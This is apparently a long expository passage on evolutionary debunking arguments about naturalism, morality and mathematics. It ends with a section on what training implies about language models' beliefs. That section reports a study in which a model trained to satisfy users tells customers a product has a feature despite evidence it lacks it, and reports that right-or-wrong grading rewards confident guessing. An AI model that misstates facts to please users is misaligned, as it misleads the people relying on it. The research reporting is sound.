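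Blondé defines metaphysical beliefs as beliefs about whether certain kinds of non-natural things exist, and there would have been no such test for them. Someone who reasoned correctly about them couldn't prove it to her companions, and her thinking used energy and could harm her mental health. Evolution would therefore not have favored a talent for metaphysics. Naturalism is a belief that non-natural things don't exist, so Blondé concludes that a naturalist has no good reason to trust it.

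Blondé admits that his evolutionary story is speculative, and he also offers evidence from disagreements among naturalists. One concerns a puzzle in which researchers put a woman called Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Many philosophers answer 1/3, because 1,000 runs of the experiment would produce about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. Others answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake at least once.

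If philosophers divide evenly between two incompatible answers, at least half of them are wrong, so lasting disagreement is some evidence of unreliability. But the puzzle is about how to use probability, not whether anything non-natural exists, so it isn't metaphysical by Blondé's own definition. He also mentions disagreement about whether there are many universes, though he concedes that some versions of that idea fall in a gray area. Disagreement about the supernatural would be better evidence, but believers in the supernatural disagree with one another at least as much as naturalists do. Blondé suggests that naturalists may be supernaturally predestined to believe in naturalism. That suggestion could explain any disagreement, so it gives us little reason to accept his view.

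Wilkins rejects Plantinga's added premise. He calls himself a naturalist because he thinks people can know only what they learn by natural means. He says these means give him no confidence that God exists, but he doesn't claim that God is impossible, and he regards his position as empirical. This view is reasonable, but it avoids the argument by giving up N as Plantinga defines it. Someone who believes there is no God can't use the same defense.

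A naturalist can still say that experience bears on her belief. If patients recovered much faster whenever strangers prayed for them, that would be strong evidence against naturalism. Barbara Forrest, whom Blondé discusses, argues that the success of scientific methods that look only for natural causes supports naturalism. Blondé replies that a method can be useful even if it can't detect everything that exists. He is right that the success of science doesn't prove naturalism, but it is evidence against views on which God often interferes in ways that scientists would notice. It is much weaker evidence against a God who works through regular laws of nature, because scientists would then expect to find what they have found.

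Evolution can therefore be tested against experience far more thoroughly than naturalism can, and a naturalist has more reason to worry about this narrower argument than about the claim that she can't trust her eyes. The narrower argument is also less damaging if it succeeds, because she would keep her ordinary and scientific beliefs and could go on weighing arguments about God, which the complete skepticism that Cross describes would not allow. Nick Matzke, commenting on Wilkins's post, observed that doubt about such metaphysical questions leads to agnosticism, and that being agnostic about whether God exists is the same as being agnostic about whether he doesn't. A theist can reply that God would have given people some ability to answer these questions, but someone who has become agnostic about God can't assume that he did.

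## Evolutionary doubts about moral and mathematical beliefs

Moral philosophers have used evolution selectively to cast doubt on beliefs about right and wrong, much as someone can give up her beliefs about God and keep her beliefs about tables and fossils. Their arguments closely resemble Plantinga's, but Moon found that hardly any of these philosophers had drawn on the debate over his argument, which was then more than two decades old.

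### Kahane's two premises

A debunking argument claims that the causal origin of a set of beliefs removes the justification for holding them. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. Causal premise: X explains why a person holds a belief.
2. Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth.
3. So her belief is unjustified.

The clearest case of a belief undermined by its cause is one chosen by flipping a coin. But every belief has causes, and most of them don't undermine it. Some writers have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, we would still have to consider the reasons Marx gave. The disease would undermine his views only if it kept good reasons from influencing them, perhaps because it also determined which reasons he found convincing.

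Debunking arguments matter so much in ethics because, as Kahane points out, people can defend some moral beliefs by appealing to others but eventually have to rely on intuition. It is hard to say, for example, what further reason anyone could give for thinking that pain is bad in itself. If we debunk such an intuition, nothing may be left to support the belief. This would not show that the belief is false, because the argument supplies only an undercutting defeater, like the foreman's remark about the red lights.

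In the evolutionary version of the argument, the causal premise is that evolution explains an intuition, and the epistemic premise is that evolution doesn't track truths about value. Attributing the intuition to genetic drift instead of selection wouldn't answer the argument, since drift is even more random.

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use such an argument against a common moral intuition. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save five. Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved an aversion to violence at close quarters, but that ways of killing at a distance are too recent for a similar aversion to have evolved. Singer concludes that the difference between the two cases has no moral importance. Both think this supports utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results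 overall.

Kahane asks why the debunking should stop there. Evolution also explains why we care about other people at all, so an egoist could use the same argument against utilitarians. It explains even more easily why we care about ourselves, so the argument works against egoism too. Singer answers that evolution can't explain equal concern for everyone, because such concern isn't adaptive. Kahane replies by imagining a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his own yard. A critic tells him that his yard isn't special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, the critic's advice is no improvement. Likewise, if our concern for relatives is unjustified, extending it to strangers doesn't justify it.

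### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) applies the doubt to all our beliefs about value, including beliefs about what we have reason to do. She targets realism about value, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. On this view, cruelty could be wrong even if everyone approved of it after the fullest reflection.

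1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must either deny or assert a relation between this influence and the independent truths about value.
3. If there is no relation, most of our beliefs about value are probably off track.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that selection favored ancestors who grasped these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
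5. So realism can't give an acceptable account of the relation.

For the first premise, Street points to judgments that people make in nearly all times and places, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favors. She then imagines creatures with opposite judgments, who think that a favor is a reason to harm the person who did it. Such creatures would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, and that these later influenced what people judged on reflection. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a fully formed moral judgment. If we had evolved more like lions, we might not blame a male for killing another male's cubs.

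Street admits that this is speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about both her evolutionary hypotheses and Joyce's. Kahane finds Street's claim that evolution "saturates" our values ambiguous. If evolution has influenced only some of them, and we can roughly tell which, we should lower our confidence in those and keep the rest. The variety of moral beliefs across cultures makes it unlikely that evolution explains them all directly. Street's argument therefore also requires that culture and reflection haven't corrected the distortions evolution introduced.

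Street defends that claim when she considers a realist who denies any relation between selection and moral truth. She compares this realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, which could arrive only by luck. The realist could answer that reflection works like a compass. Street replies that we can test a judgment about value only against other judgments about value, and that selection has contaminated those too.

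This reply may underestimate reflection. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with the beliefs of a competent mathematician. If people sometimes believe things because they recognize good reasons, an account that mentions only scientific causes is incomplete for both kinds of belief. Street would ask how creatures with our history came to recognize moral reasons. A realist who answers that recognizing them helped those creatures survive has accepted the other horn of the dilemma.

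There, Street compares two explanations of why people think they should care for their children. On the "tracking account", the belief is true, and grasping such truths helped our ancestors. On her "adaptive link account", parents who had the belief looked after their children and so left more descendants. The belief links a situation with a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Her account doesn't need independent truths about value, and it is clearer about how the belief helped. It also explains why people tend to favor their own group over outsiders. Many of us now think this tendency is mistaken, so a realist can hardly say that it evolved because it tracked a truth.

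She accepts that knowing the truth about fires and predators usually helps, because a fire can burn you and a predator can eat you. But some kinds of truth aren't useful to know. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the equipment would use energy. Many realists think that moral truths cause nothing at all, so they need to explain how missing one could ever have been dangerous.

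Some realists identify moral facts with natural facts, which can have effects. Street replies that they still have to say which natural facts these are and why noticing them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. This is a fair demand, but realists may be able to meet it. If what is good for people consists partly in health and companionship, for example, our ancestors had plenty of reason to notice it.

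### Joyce's version

Richard Joyce published a similar argument in the same year. According to Kahane, Joyce says that the best account of how our moral sense evolved "nowhere presupposes" that any moral belief is true. He concludes that we have no grounds for keeping our moral beliefs.

Joyce and Street reach different conclusions because they disagree about what is open to revision. Joyce thinks that moral judgments are, by their meaning, claims about norms that hold whatever anyone wants. He therefore accepts that our moral beliefs are unjustified, and suggests we might keep morality as a useful fiction. He can still say that we have reasons to do this, because he thinks practical reasons depend on our own desires. Street finds such widespread skepticism implausible and rejects realism instead. If what is valuable depends on what we value, evolution could shape our values without leading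 us away from the truth.

In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane objects that debunking doesn't usually work in Street's way. Suppose a man tells us about a new species of bird, and we then learn that he is a pathological liar. We stop believing what he said about the bird, but we don't conclude that facts about birds depend on our beliefs. The example favors Joyce's conclusion. Still, we have plenty of other evidence that birds exist independently of us, and most people are surer that torture is wrong than that any theory of moral truth is correct, so someone who has to give up one could reasonably give up the theory.

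### Third-factor explanations

Many realists accept that moral truths don't cause moral beliefs and look for something else that connects them. Moon calls this the third-factor response. David Enoch assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors toward moral beliefs that promoted survival, so if survival is good, those beliefs are at least roughly true, even though nobody detected the moral truths themselves. Erik Wielenberg assumes that any creature with certain cognitive faculties has certain moral rights. If a creature needs those faculties to believe that it has these rights, then any creature that believes it has them is correct.

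Moon restates the debate in Plantinga's terms. Let Rₘ be the claim that the faculties behind our basic moral beliefs are generally reliable, MR be moral realism, and G be Enoch's claim that survival is good. The debunker says that P(Rₘ | E and MR) is low. Enoch can agree but add that P(Rₘ | E and MR and G) is fairly high.

Some invented figures show how both could be right. Suppose that ten moral codes are equally likely to be the true one, and that only three of them treat survival as good. Suppose also that our evolved beliefs would be mostly true under two of those three codes and under none of the others. Then:

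P(Rₘ | E and MR) = 2/10 = 0.2

P(Rₘ | E and MR and G) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

The improvement comes entirely from G, which is itself a moral belief. Benjamin Fraser objects that we need other grounds for G, because the debunker's theory predicts that we will find our moral intuitions compelling whether or not they are true. Darwin imagined people who had evolved to be like bees, whose unmarried females thought it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers. A philosopher among these creatures could assume that the good of the hive matters most and calculate that her own moral faculties were probably reliable.

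Knut Skarsaune tries to avoid such an assumption in *Darwin and moral realism*. He argues that a realist can safely accept one horn of Street's dilemma if a particular claim about value is true, and the other if it is false. Either way, evolution gives her no new reason to worry. But the argument doesn't establish whether the claim is true, and it may be little comfort to someone who wants to know whether her moral beliefs are reliable.

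Moon thinks that whether Enoch may use G depends on when he uses it. If Enoch already has a defeater for Rₘ, he can't remove it with G, because G comes from the faculties in doubt. But he might use G as a defeater-deflector, to stop the low probability from becoming a defeater. The man in Moon's example who knew he was immune to the pill XX could rely on a belief from his own faculties in this way. So it isn't enough to object that Enoch's reply is circular. Moon suspects, however, that a moral realist is more like the diner who formed her beliefs about colors after unknowingly eating YY, though he says he can't yet justify this.

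Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, doubts that even the man with the pill avoids a defeater. He imagines two people who have taken XX. Anton is immune and remembers a scientist telling him so beforehand. Bert isn't immune, but the pill has given him an equally vivid false memory of the same conversation. Neither can tell from his own perspective whether he is immune. Klenk concludes that Anton may trust his memory only if facts outside his awareness, such as his actual immunity, can determine whether he has a defeater. Even if they can, Klenk argues, moral realists can't use Moon's solution.

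His example is persuasive if Anton knows that XX can produce false memories of this kind. It also shows that the pill cases differ greatly from ethics, because Anton's memory was sound before he took the pill, whereas nobody formed moral beliefs before evolution had influenced them.

### A test without moral assumptions

Critics of Enoch want a reason to trust our moral beliefs that doesn't depend on any of those beliefs. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Katia Vavova examines this demand, which could rest on either of two rules. Under the strict rule, we should give up a belief unless we have good independent reason to think it is true. Under the milder rule, we should give it up only if we have good independent reason to think it is mistaken.

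Our moral beliefs fail the strict rule because, once we set all of them aside, nothing is left to support any of them. Perception fails it too, because if we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we have no reason to think that they represent our surroundings accurately. The strict rule therefore leads to general skepticism, whether or not evolution shaped our beliefs.

Under the milder rule, the debunker has to show that we are probably wrong, which Vavova argues is impossible without moral assumptions. We can say that the wind has carried Street's boat off course only if we have some idea where Bermuda is. Similarly, if we know nothing about what is valuable, we can't say that caring for one's children leads away from it.

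Street does offer a reason to expect error. So many judgments about value are possible that selection would have needed extraordinary luck to push us toward the true ones. But this treats the possible judgments as about equally likely to be true, including the judgment that we should scream at purple things. Plantinga made the same kind of assumption when he gave each belief a 0.5 chance of being true, but he at least argued for it. Someone who dismisses a duty to scream at purple things as absurd is already using her moral beliefs, so the debunker can't allow her to exclude it. But then the debunker needs some other way to justify the odds.

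A debunker could respond that perception and morality differ. When we use our senses to study our senses, we find light, eyes and nerves, and we can explain why animals that saw predators did better than animals that didn't. We could have found instead that our eyes responded to nothing outside us. Enoch's explanation seems to set an easier test, because many moral codes could pass a similar one by their own standards, as the bee philosopher's did. This difference favors perception, but it shows only that moral beliefs have weaker support, not that they are probably false.

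In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have a reason but can correct ourselves. The tendency to favor one's own group is an example of the second possibility. People can recognize it as a bias because they also believe that a stranger's suffering matters. They are using some moral beliefs to correct others, as Singer does when he asks whether it matters how recently people invented a way of killing. A debunker who allows no moral beliefs can't identify any particular error.

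### Numbers and lions

Philosophers have compared morality with mathematics since Plato, who likened knowledge of the Good to knowledge of geometry. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, quotes G. E. Moore's example of a man who concludes that 5 + 7 + 9 = 34 because he first took 5 + 7 to be 25. He adds the 9 correctly, but his total is wrong because of the earlier mistake. Street worries that moral reflection can likewise be careful at every step and still go wrong if its starting points are wrong.

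Realists about mathematics think that numbers exist independently of us, and usually that numbers are abstract, so they have no location and cause nothing. The Benacerraf-Field challenge, named after the philosophers Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field, asks such realists to explain why our mathematical beliefs match the facts about these objects. We can explain why our beliefs about birds match the facts by saying that light from birds reaches our eyes, but abstract numbers can't affect us in this way. Field holds that we have reason to give up our belief in a theory if it would be a huge coincidence for that belief to be correct.

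*Old Wine in New Bottles* (Klenk, 2017) relates the Benacerraf-Field challenge to Street's argument, and the two have much in common. But the Benacerraf-Field challenge doesn't depend on any claim about evolution. Even if we learned all our mathematical beliefs at school, a realist would still have to explain how the teachers got them right.

Most moral debunkers don't want to debunk arithmetic as well. Joyce says his argument would be refuted if it also showed that we were unjustified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks the argument doesn't extend to mathematics because we can't see how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped our ancestors unless it was true.

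Clarke-Doane tests this with an example in which two creatures are behind some bushes, with one lion on the left and another on the right. One creature believes that 1 + 1 = 2, and the other believes that 1 + 1 = 0. The second creature is more likely to walk out and be eaten, because it concludes that there are no lions. It seems that we can't explain this without saying that 1 + 1 really is 2.

But Clarke-Doane says that we can explain the first creature's advantage with a logical truth about lions, without assuming that "1 + 1 = 2" is true. If there is a lion on the left, a different lion on the right and no others in either place, then there is a lion and a different lion in those places, and no others. This statement doesn't mention numbers, and it would hold even if numbers didn't exist. If there were no numbers, the creature's belief in the equation would resemble Paul's belief about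 the witch-tree, which saves him only because the branches really are low.

One objection is that a truth about lions can't explain why the belief was useful in general, since it also helped with cliffs and berries. Clarke-Doane can generalize from lions to all properties, but that takes second-order logic, and he grants that many philosophers find our knowledge of second-order logic as puzzling as our knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests using a sentence pattern with a blank, which we fill in with "lion" or "berry" as needed. This seems enough for his purpose, because selection acted on creatures that encountered particular things, such as a lion, rather than all properties at once.

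Clarke-Doane adds that Joyce wouldn't have solved the problem even if the explanation did need the truth of arithmetic. Every logical truth follows trivially from every explanation, including an explanation of why someone believes that truth, so this can't explain why our logical beliefs are reliable. It might help to show that they are justified, but Field was asking about reliability. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), Clarke-Doane had already concluded that the evolutionary challenge is as much a problem for realism about mathematics as for realism about morality.

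### Whether our beliefs could easily have been false

If evolution raises the same problem for moral and mathematical beliefs, the problem may be serious for both or for neither. To find out which, Clarke-Doane considers two ways learning where a belief came from might undermine it.

Learning how a belief evolved might show that we would have held it even if it had been false. Michael Ruse argues this way about morality. He imagines two worlds that differ only in whether there is an objective morality, and says that people in both would have the same moral beliefs. But basic moral truths, like mathematical truths, are usually thought to hold in every possible world, and if they do, one of Ruse's worlds is impossible. If we allow impossible cases, asking whether we would still hold a belief if it were false casts doubt on far too many beliefs. For example, if atoms arranged in the shape of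 a chair somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still believe that there was a chair, but this gives us no reason to doubt that chairs exist.

Alternatively, the information might show that the belief could easily have been false. If the truth itself couldn't have been different, this would be so only if we could easily have believed something else. Yet debunkers often suggest that evolution was almost bound to give us our basic values. If so, and if those values are correct, we couldn't easily have held mistaken ones.

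The same reasoning raises a problem for the claim that reliable moral beliefs are improbable. If a basic moral claim is necessarily true, its objective probability is 1. If evolution was also nearly certain to make us believe it, the objective probability that we would have a true belief was close to 1. So the debunker's low P(Rₘ | E and MR) can't be an objective probability unless she already knows that our basic moral beliefs are false or that we might easily have had different ones. She could say she means epistemic probability, as Plantinga did when Wunder raised a similar problem about the necessity of God's existence.

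Clarke-Doane proposes a principle he calls Modal Security, which says that information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they pass both tests. He says he isn't certain that the principle is correct, but if it is, evolution alone doesn't undermine our moral or mathematical beliefs.

Learning where a belief came from may give someone reason to check it, even if the belief couldn't easily have been false. Imagine a sect whose members have always believed that certain forty-digit numbers are prime. Their traditions are so rigid that no member could easily have believed anything else, and the numbers happen to be prime. A member then discovers that the founders chose the numbers for how they sounded when chanted. It would be strange if this gave her no reason to check them. Clarke-Doane could reply that a tradition based on sound might easily have included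 other numbers, so her beliefs could easily have been false. But the discovery still seems troubling if we stipulate that the tradition couldn't easily have included others, perhaps because only these numbers suited the founders' language and religion. The member can at least check the numbers by dividing, whereas a realist has no such independent way to check her most basic moral beliefs or the axioms of mathematics.

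### Doubting one subject and doubting everything

Plantinga's argument and these narrower ones all give a belief's origin as a reason to doubt its truth, but they have different consequences for the doubter.

| Argument | Beliefs in doubt | What the doubter can still trust | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantinga | All the naturalist's beliefs | Nothing | Nobody can rationally accept N and E |
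| Joyce | Moral beliefs | Perception, science and her own desires | Moral skepticism |
| Street | All beliefs about value, if realism is true | Perception and science | Rejection of realism about value |
| Benacerraf-Field | Mathematical beliefs, if realism is true | Perception | An explanation, or doubt about realism |

*Global Evolutionary Arguments* describes the charge that Plantinga's argument defeats itself. Joyce avoids this charge because he trusts biology and doubts only morality. Kahane likewise assumes that evolution made our senses reliable. These narrower arguments therefore depend on rejecting Plantinga's estimate. If the content of beliefs had no effect on behavior, selection would favor true beliefs about predators no more than true beliefs about duties, and Street's contrast between them would disappear.

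Street's argument is harder to limit than Joyce's because it targets truths about what we have reason to *believe* as well as what we have reason to do. Suppose a realist accepted that all her beliefs about reasons were unjustified. She would then have no justification for thinking that the evidence for evolution was a reason to believe in it, or that Street's argument was a reason to change her mind. Kahane mentions this as one way to show that such complete skepticism is incoherent. Street can answer that the problem arises only for realists and is another reason to reject realism.

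Someone who distrusted all mathematics would also lose part of her evidence about evolution, because biologists use mathematics to work out how likely a useful gene is to survive. She might try to restate biology without referring to numbers, as Clarke-Doane does with the lions. This is easy for two lions but much harder for the statistics of a large population.

A naturalist with a good answer to Plantinga may still have no answer to evolutionary doubts about moral and mathematical beliefs. A causal theory of content may help her defend her beliefs about tigers, but it can't help her defend beliefs about numbers or moral truths if numbers and moral truths have no effects. She could keep trusting her senses and either give up realism about morality and mathematics or accept a third-factor explanation, admitting that it starts from the kind of beliefs it is meant to defend.

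## What training implies about a learned system's beliefs

Engineers who train an artificial system judge it by its outputs, much as natural selection acts on what organisms do. Both are forms of behavioral selection, which keeps or changes a system according to its behavior. If behavioral selection has no tendency to favor true beliefs, Plantinga's doubt should extend to trained systems. These systems also make good test cases because researchers know what the training favored, can repeat it with a different target, and can inspect and alter the system's internal states, which they can't do with ancestral hominids.

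Most of the relevant studies are about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values.

### Training on prediction and training on reward

Pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, uses a prediction objective, which scores a system on how well it predicts data. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Training then adjusts the model slightly to give the actual next word a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

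Reward-based training scores a system on what it does rather than on how well it predicts, and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate several of a language model's answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. A second program usually learns to predict the ratings, so that people don't have to read every answer.

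### Whether a next-word predictor can have beliefs

Some researchers think pre-training alone shows that a language model has no beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a basic model only works out which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. He said it may contain knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

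Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. An investor who cares only about her returns still needs beliefs about companies. Similarly, a model might predict words better by keeping track of which statements are true. They don't claim that it must, and they cite work on situations in which selection does not favor accurate beliefs, or even favors having no beliefs. They conclude that the question is largely empirical.

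Some evidence suggests that predictors keep track of more than the next word. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s and has two hidden settings. In either setting, its next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After that, the first setting leads to a long run of 0s and the second to a long run of 1s. A system would not need to distinguish the settings to predict the next symbol, but it would need to do so to predict the symbols after that. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports tests of language models on sequences from 40 processes with hidden states. The models' internal activity carried more information about the hidden states than predicting the next symbol required. The amount of extra information followed what theory predicted for each process, including a process where theory predicted none and the tests found none.

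The "belief state" in that study is a technical term for a set of probabilities over hidden states, and whether a model has beliefs in the ordinary sense is a further question. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a purely pre-trained model does not, even if it represents the world. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant is not defective just because you aren't one. Hofweber and colleagues think the internal states of a pre-trained model are defective only if they contribute to bad predictions of text. If an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world helped the model learn the text more efficiently, its inaccuracy would not be a defect. They allow that later training for truthfulness could make accuracy a standard for these states and so turn them into beliefs.

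This argument may prove too much, because it would also imply that humans have no beliefs. Natural selection favors reproduction, so by the same reasoning, an evolved brain's states would be defective only if they reduced fitness. If a naturalist answers that some brain states increase fitness by being right about things, then a model's states could improve its predictions in the same way.

### Four conditions for belief

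*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Accuracy: the state is mostly right about questions on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. Coherence: the model doesn't represent both a statement and its denial as true, and rewording a statement makes no difference.
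3. Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

They connect the first condition with Davidson's principle of charity. Researchers have to begin with settled and obvious facts, just as an interpreter begins with remarks about the weather rather than monetary policy.

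Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity and classifies a statement as true or false. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), one probe reading a middle layer of Llama-3-8B was right about unambiguous statements 94 percent of the time. Probes also show that a model can encode whether a statement is true early in its processing and still produce a wrong answer.

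A probe's accuracy on one set of statements can be misleading. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes that classified scientific statements correctly more than 80 percent of the time. When they tested similar probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to about 40 percent, worse than guessing. Adding other negated statements to the training raised it to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently relied on something that correlated with truth in the first set of statements but not in the second.

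Coherence alone does no better. A method called Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, without telling it which is true. The probe has to be confident and assign the two statements probabilities that add up to 1. A probe can do this perfectly by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple factual sentences, most of the probes did something like this, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent.

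The condition of use also keeps us from attributing a belief to a model just because a probe can extract accurate information from it, since the model itself might never use that information. Suppose a man's uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong, and the man makes excellent forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle says, but his uncle doesn't believe them or act on them.

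Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal representation by changing that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the original representation was guiding its answer.

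Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. In large models they found strong accuracy, moderate coherence and, when they trained the probes on varied data, a consistent representation of truth across subjects. When they altered the models' activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' behavior reliably changed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence but treats approximate coherence as worth measuring, which seems reasonable, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

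These results count against the claim that selection for outputs can never produce internal states that track truth. They don't settle Plantinga's question about content, because he could say that the activity the researchers altered would have had the same effects whatever its content. But that activity differs between true and false statements on many subjects and guides answers that depend on the difference, so he would still need a theory on which the activity's content has nothing to do with those statements.

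### Predicting the world and predicting what people write

A system that predicts the weather has to get the weather right, but a system that predicts text has to get the text right, including its mistakes. Many people believe, wrongly, that goldfish forget everything after a few seconds. Suppose that 70 out of 100 texts on the subject repeat this and 30 correct it. A standard prediction objective penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. If the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.7, its average penalty is:

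−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

If the model gives the misconception a probability of only 0.05 because the misconception is false, its average penalty is about 2.11. Training will therefore push the model to repeat the misconception.

The model could do still better by keeping track of who is writing. Suppose 60 of the texts come from joke books and casual conversations, and all of them repeat the misconception. The other 40 come from books about animals, and 30 of those texts correct it. A model that distinguished the two kinds of text could reduce its average penalty to about 0.22, but it would need information about what careful writers say as well as what everyone else says. So a false statement about goldfish in a model's completion of a joke is weak evidence that the model represents the statement as true.

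A model trained to predict text may still represent only what careful writers say, rather than what is true. If careful writers all make the same mistake, the prediction objective does not train the model to correct it. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a probe trained on settled facts might have found a representation of "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can't easily rule this out, because they need statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes, and all these properties coincide on such statements. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude claims such as "humans have free will" from tests of accuracy, and the same reasoning would exclude claims about whether God exists.

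Even a model's errors can be defined by its training text instead of by the world. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, even true ones. Repeating a false statement from Wikipedia does not count as a hallucination.

The source of the text also limits what we can infer about evolution from language models. A model learns from text by people who had already looked at goldfish, tested the fish's memory and written down the results. If the model ends up with mostly true beliefs, this may be because those people's beliefs were mostly true, which is the point in dispute. Language models show that selection for outputs can preserve truths already in the data. Our ancestors had no such text, though they had predators, food and weather to respond to.

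### Confident errors

Even a model trained only on true statements will usually produce some false ones. In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why both stages of training lead to such answers.

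For pre-training, they compare producing statements with judging them. Consider a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors, and suppose we use the model as a judge, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model often misjudges statements, it must also produce errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ

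Here V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of erroneous ones. For a birthday question there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. A prediction objective tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave those statements too much or too little probability overall could improve its score by correcting the total. For example, if the misjudgment rate is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate must be at least 18 percent.

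Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, though it will get Einstein's right if it has seen it many times. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will get such facts wrong from the share that appear only once in the training data, since this indicates how many similar facts never appear at all. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a pre-trained model to be wrong about at least 20 percent of all birthday facts.

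A language model can produce a false statement without having a false belief. Suppose it has learned that a biography usually gives a date at a certain point, but has no information about which date belongs to this person. It should spread its probability over all 365 dates. That distribution accurately reflects the missing information, but to produce text the model has to output one date, so it will almost certainly state a wrong date as fact.

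Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, but nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined discourage this by grading each answer as right or wrong and giving no credit for admitting ignorance. On such tests, a model with only a 1 in 365 chance of being right still scores better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80 percent sure has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1, if it answers, and does better to say it doesn't know. At 95 percent, the expected score is 0.95 − (0.05 × 9), or 0.5, so the model should answer.

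Grading answers only as right or wrong selects for guessing, much as dangerous predators select for running at every rustle in the grass. Neither behavior shows what the system or animal believes.

### Statements and measured beliefs

Training on human feedback can separate what a model states from what it apparently believes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The study used a simulated shop in which a model advises a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The model has evidence that the cheapest product has the feature, evidence that it lacks the feature, or no information either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small model, claimed that the product had the feature before and after training to satisfy users.

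| Information the model has | Claims before training | Claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also measured the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each answer. They concluded that the model had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it.

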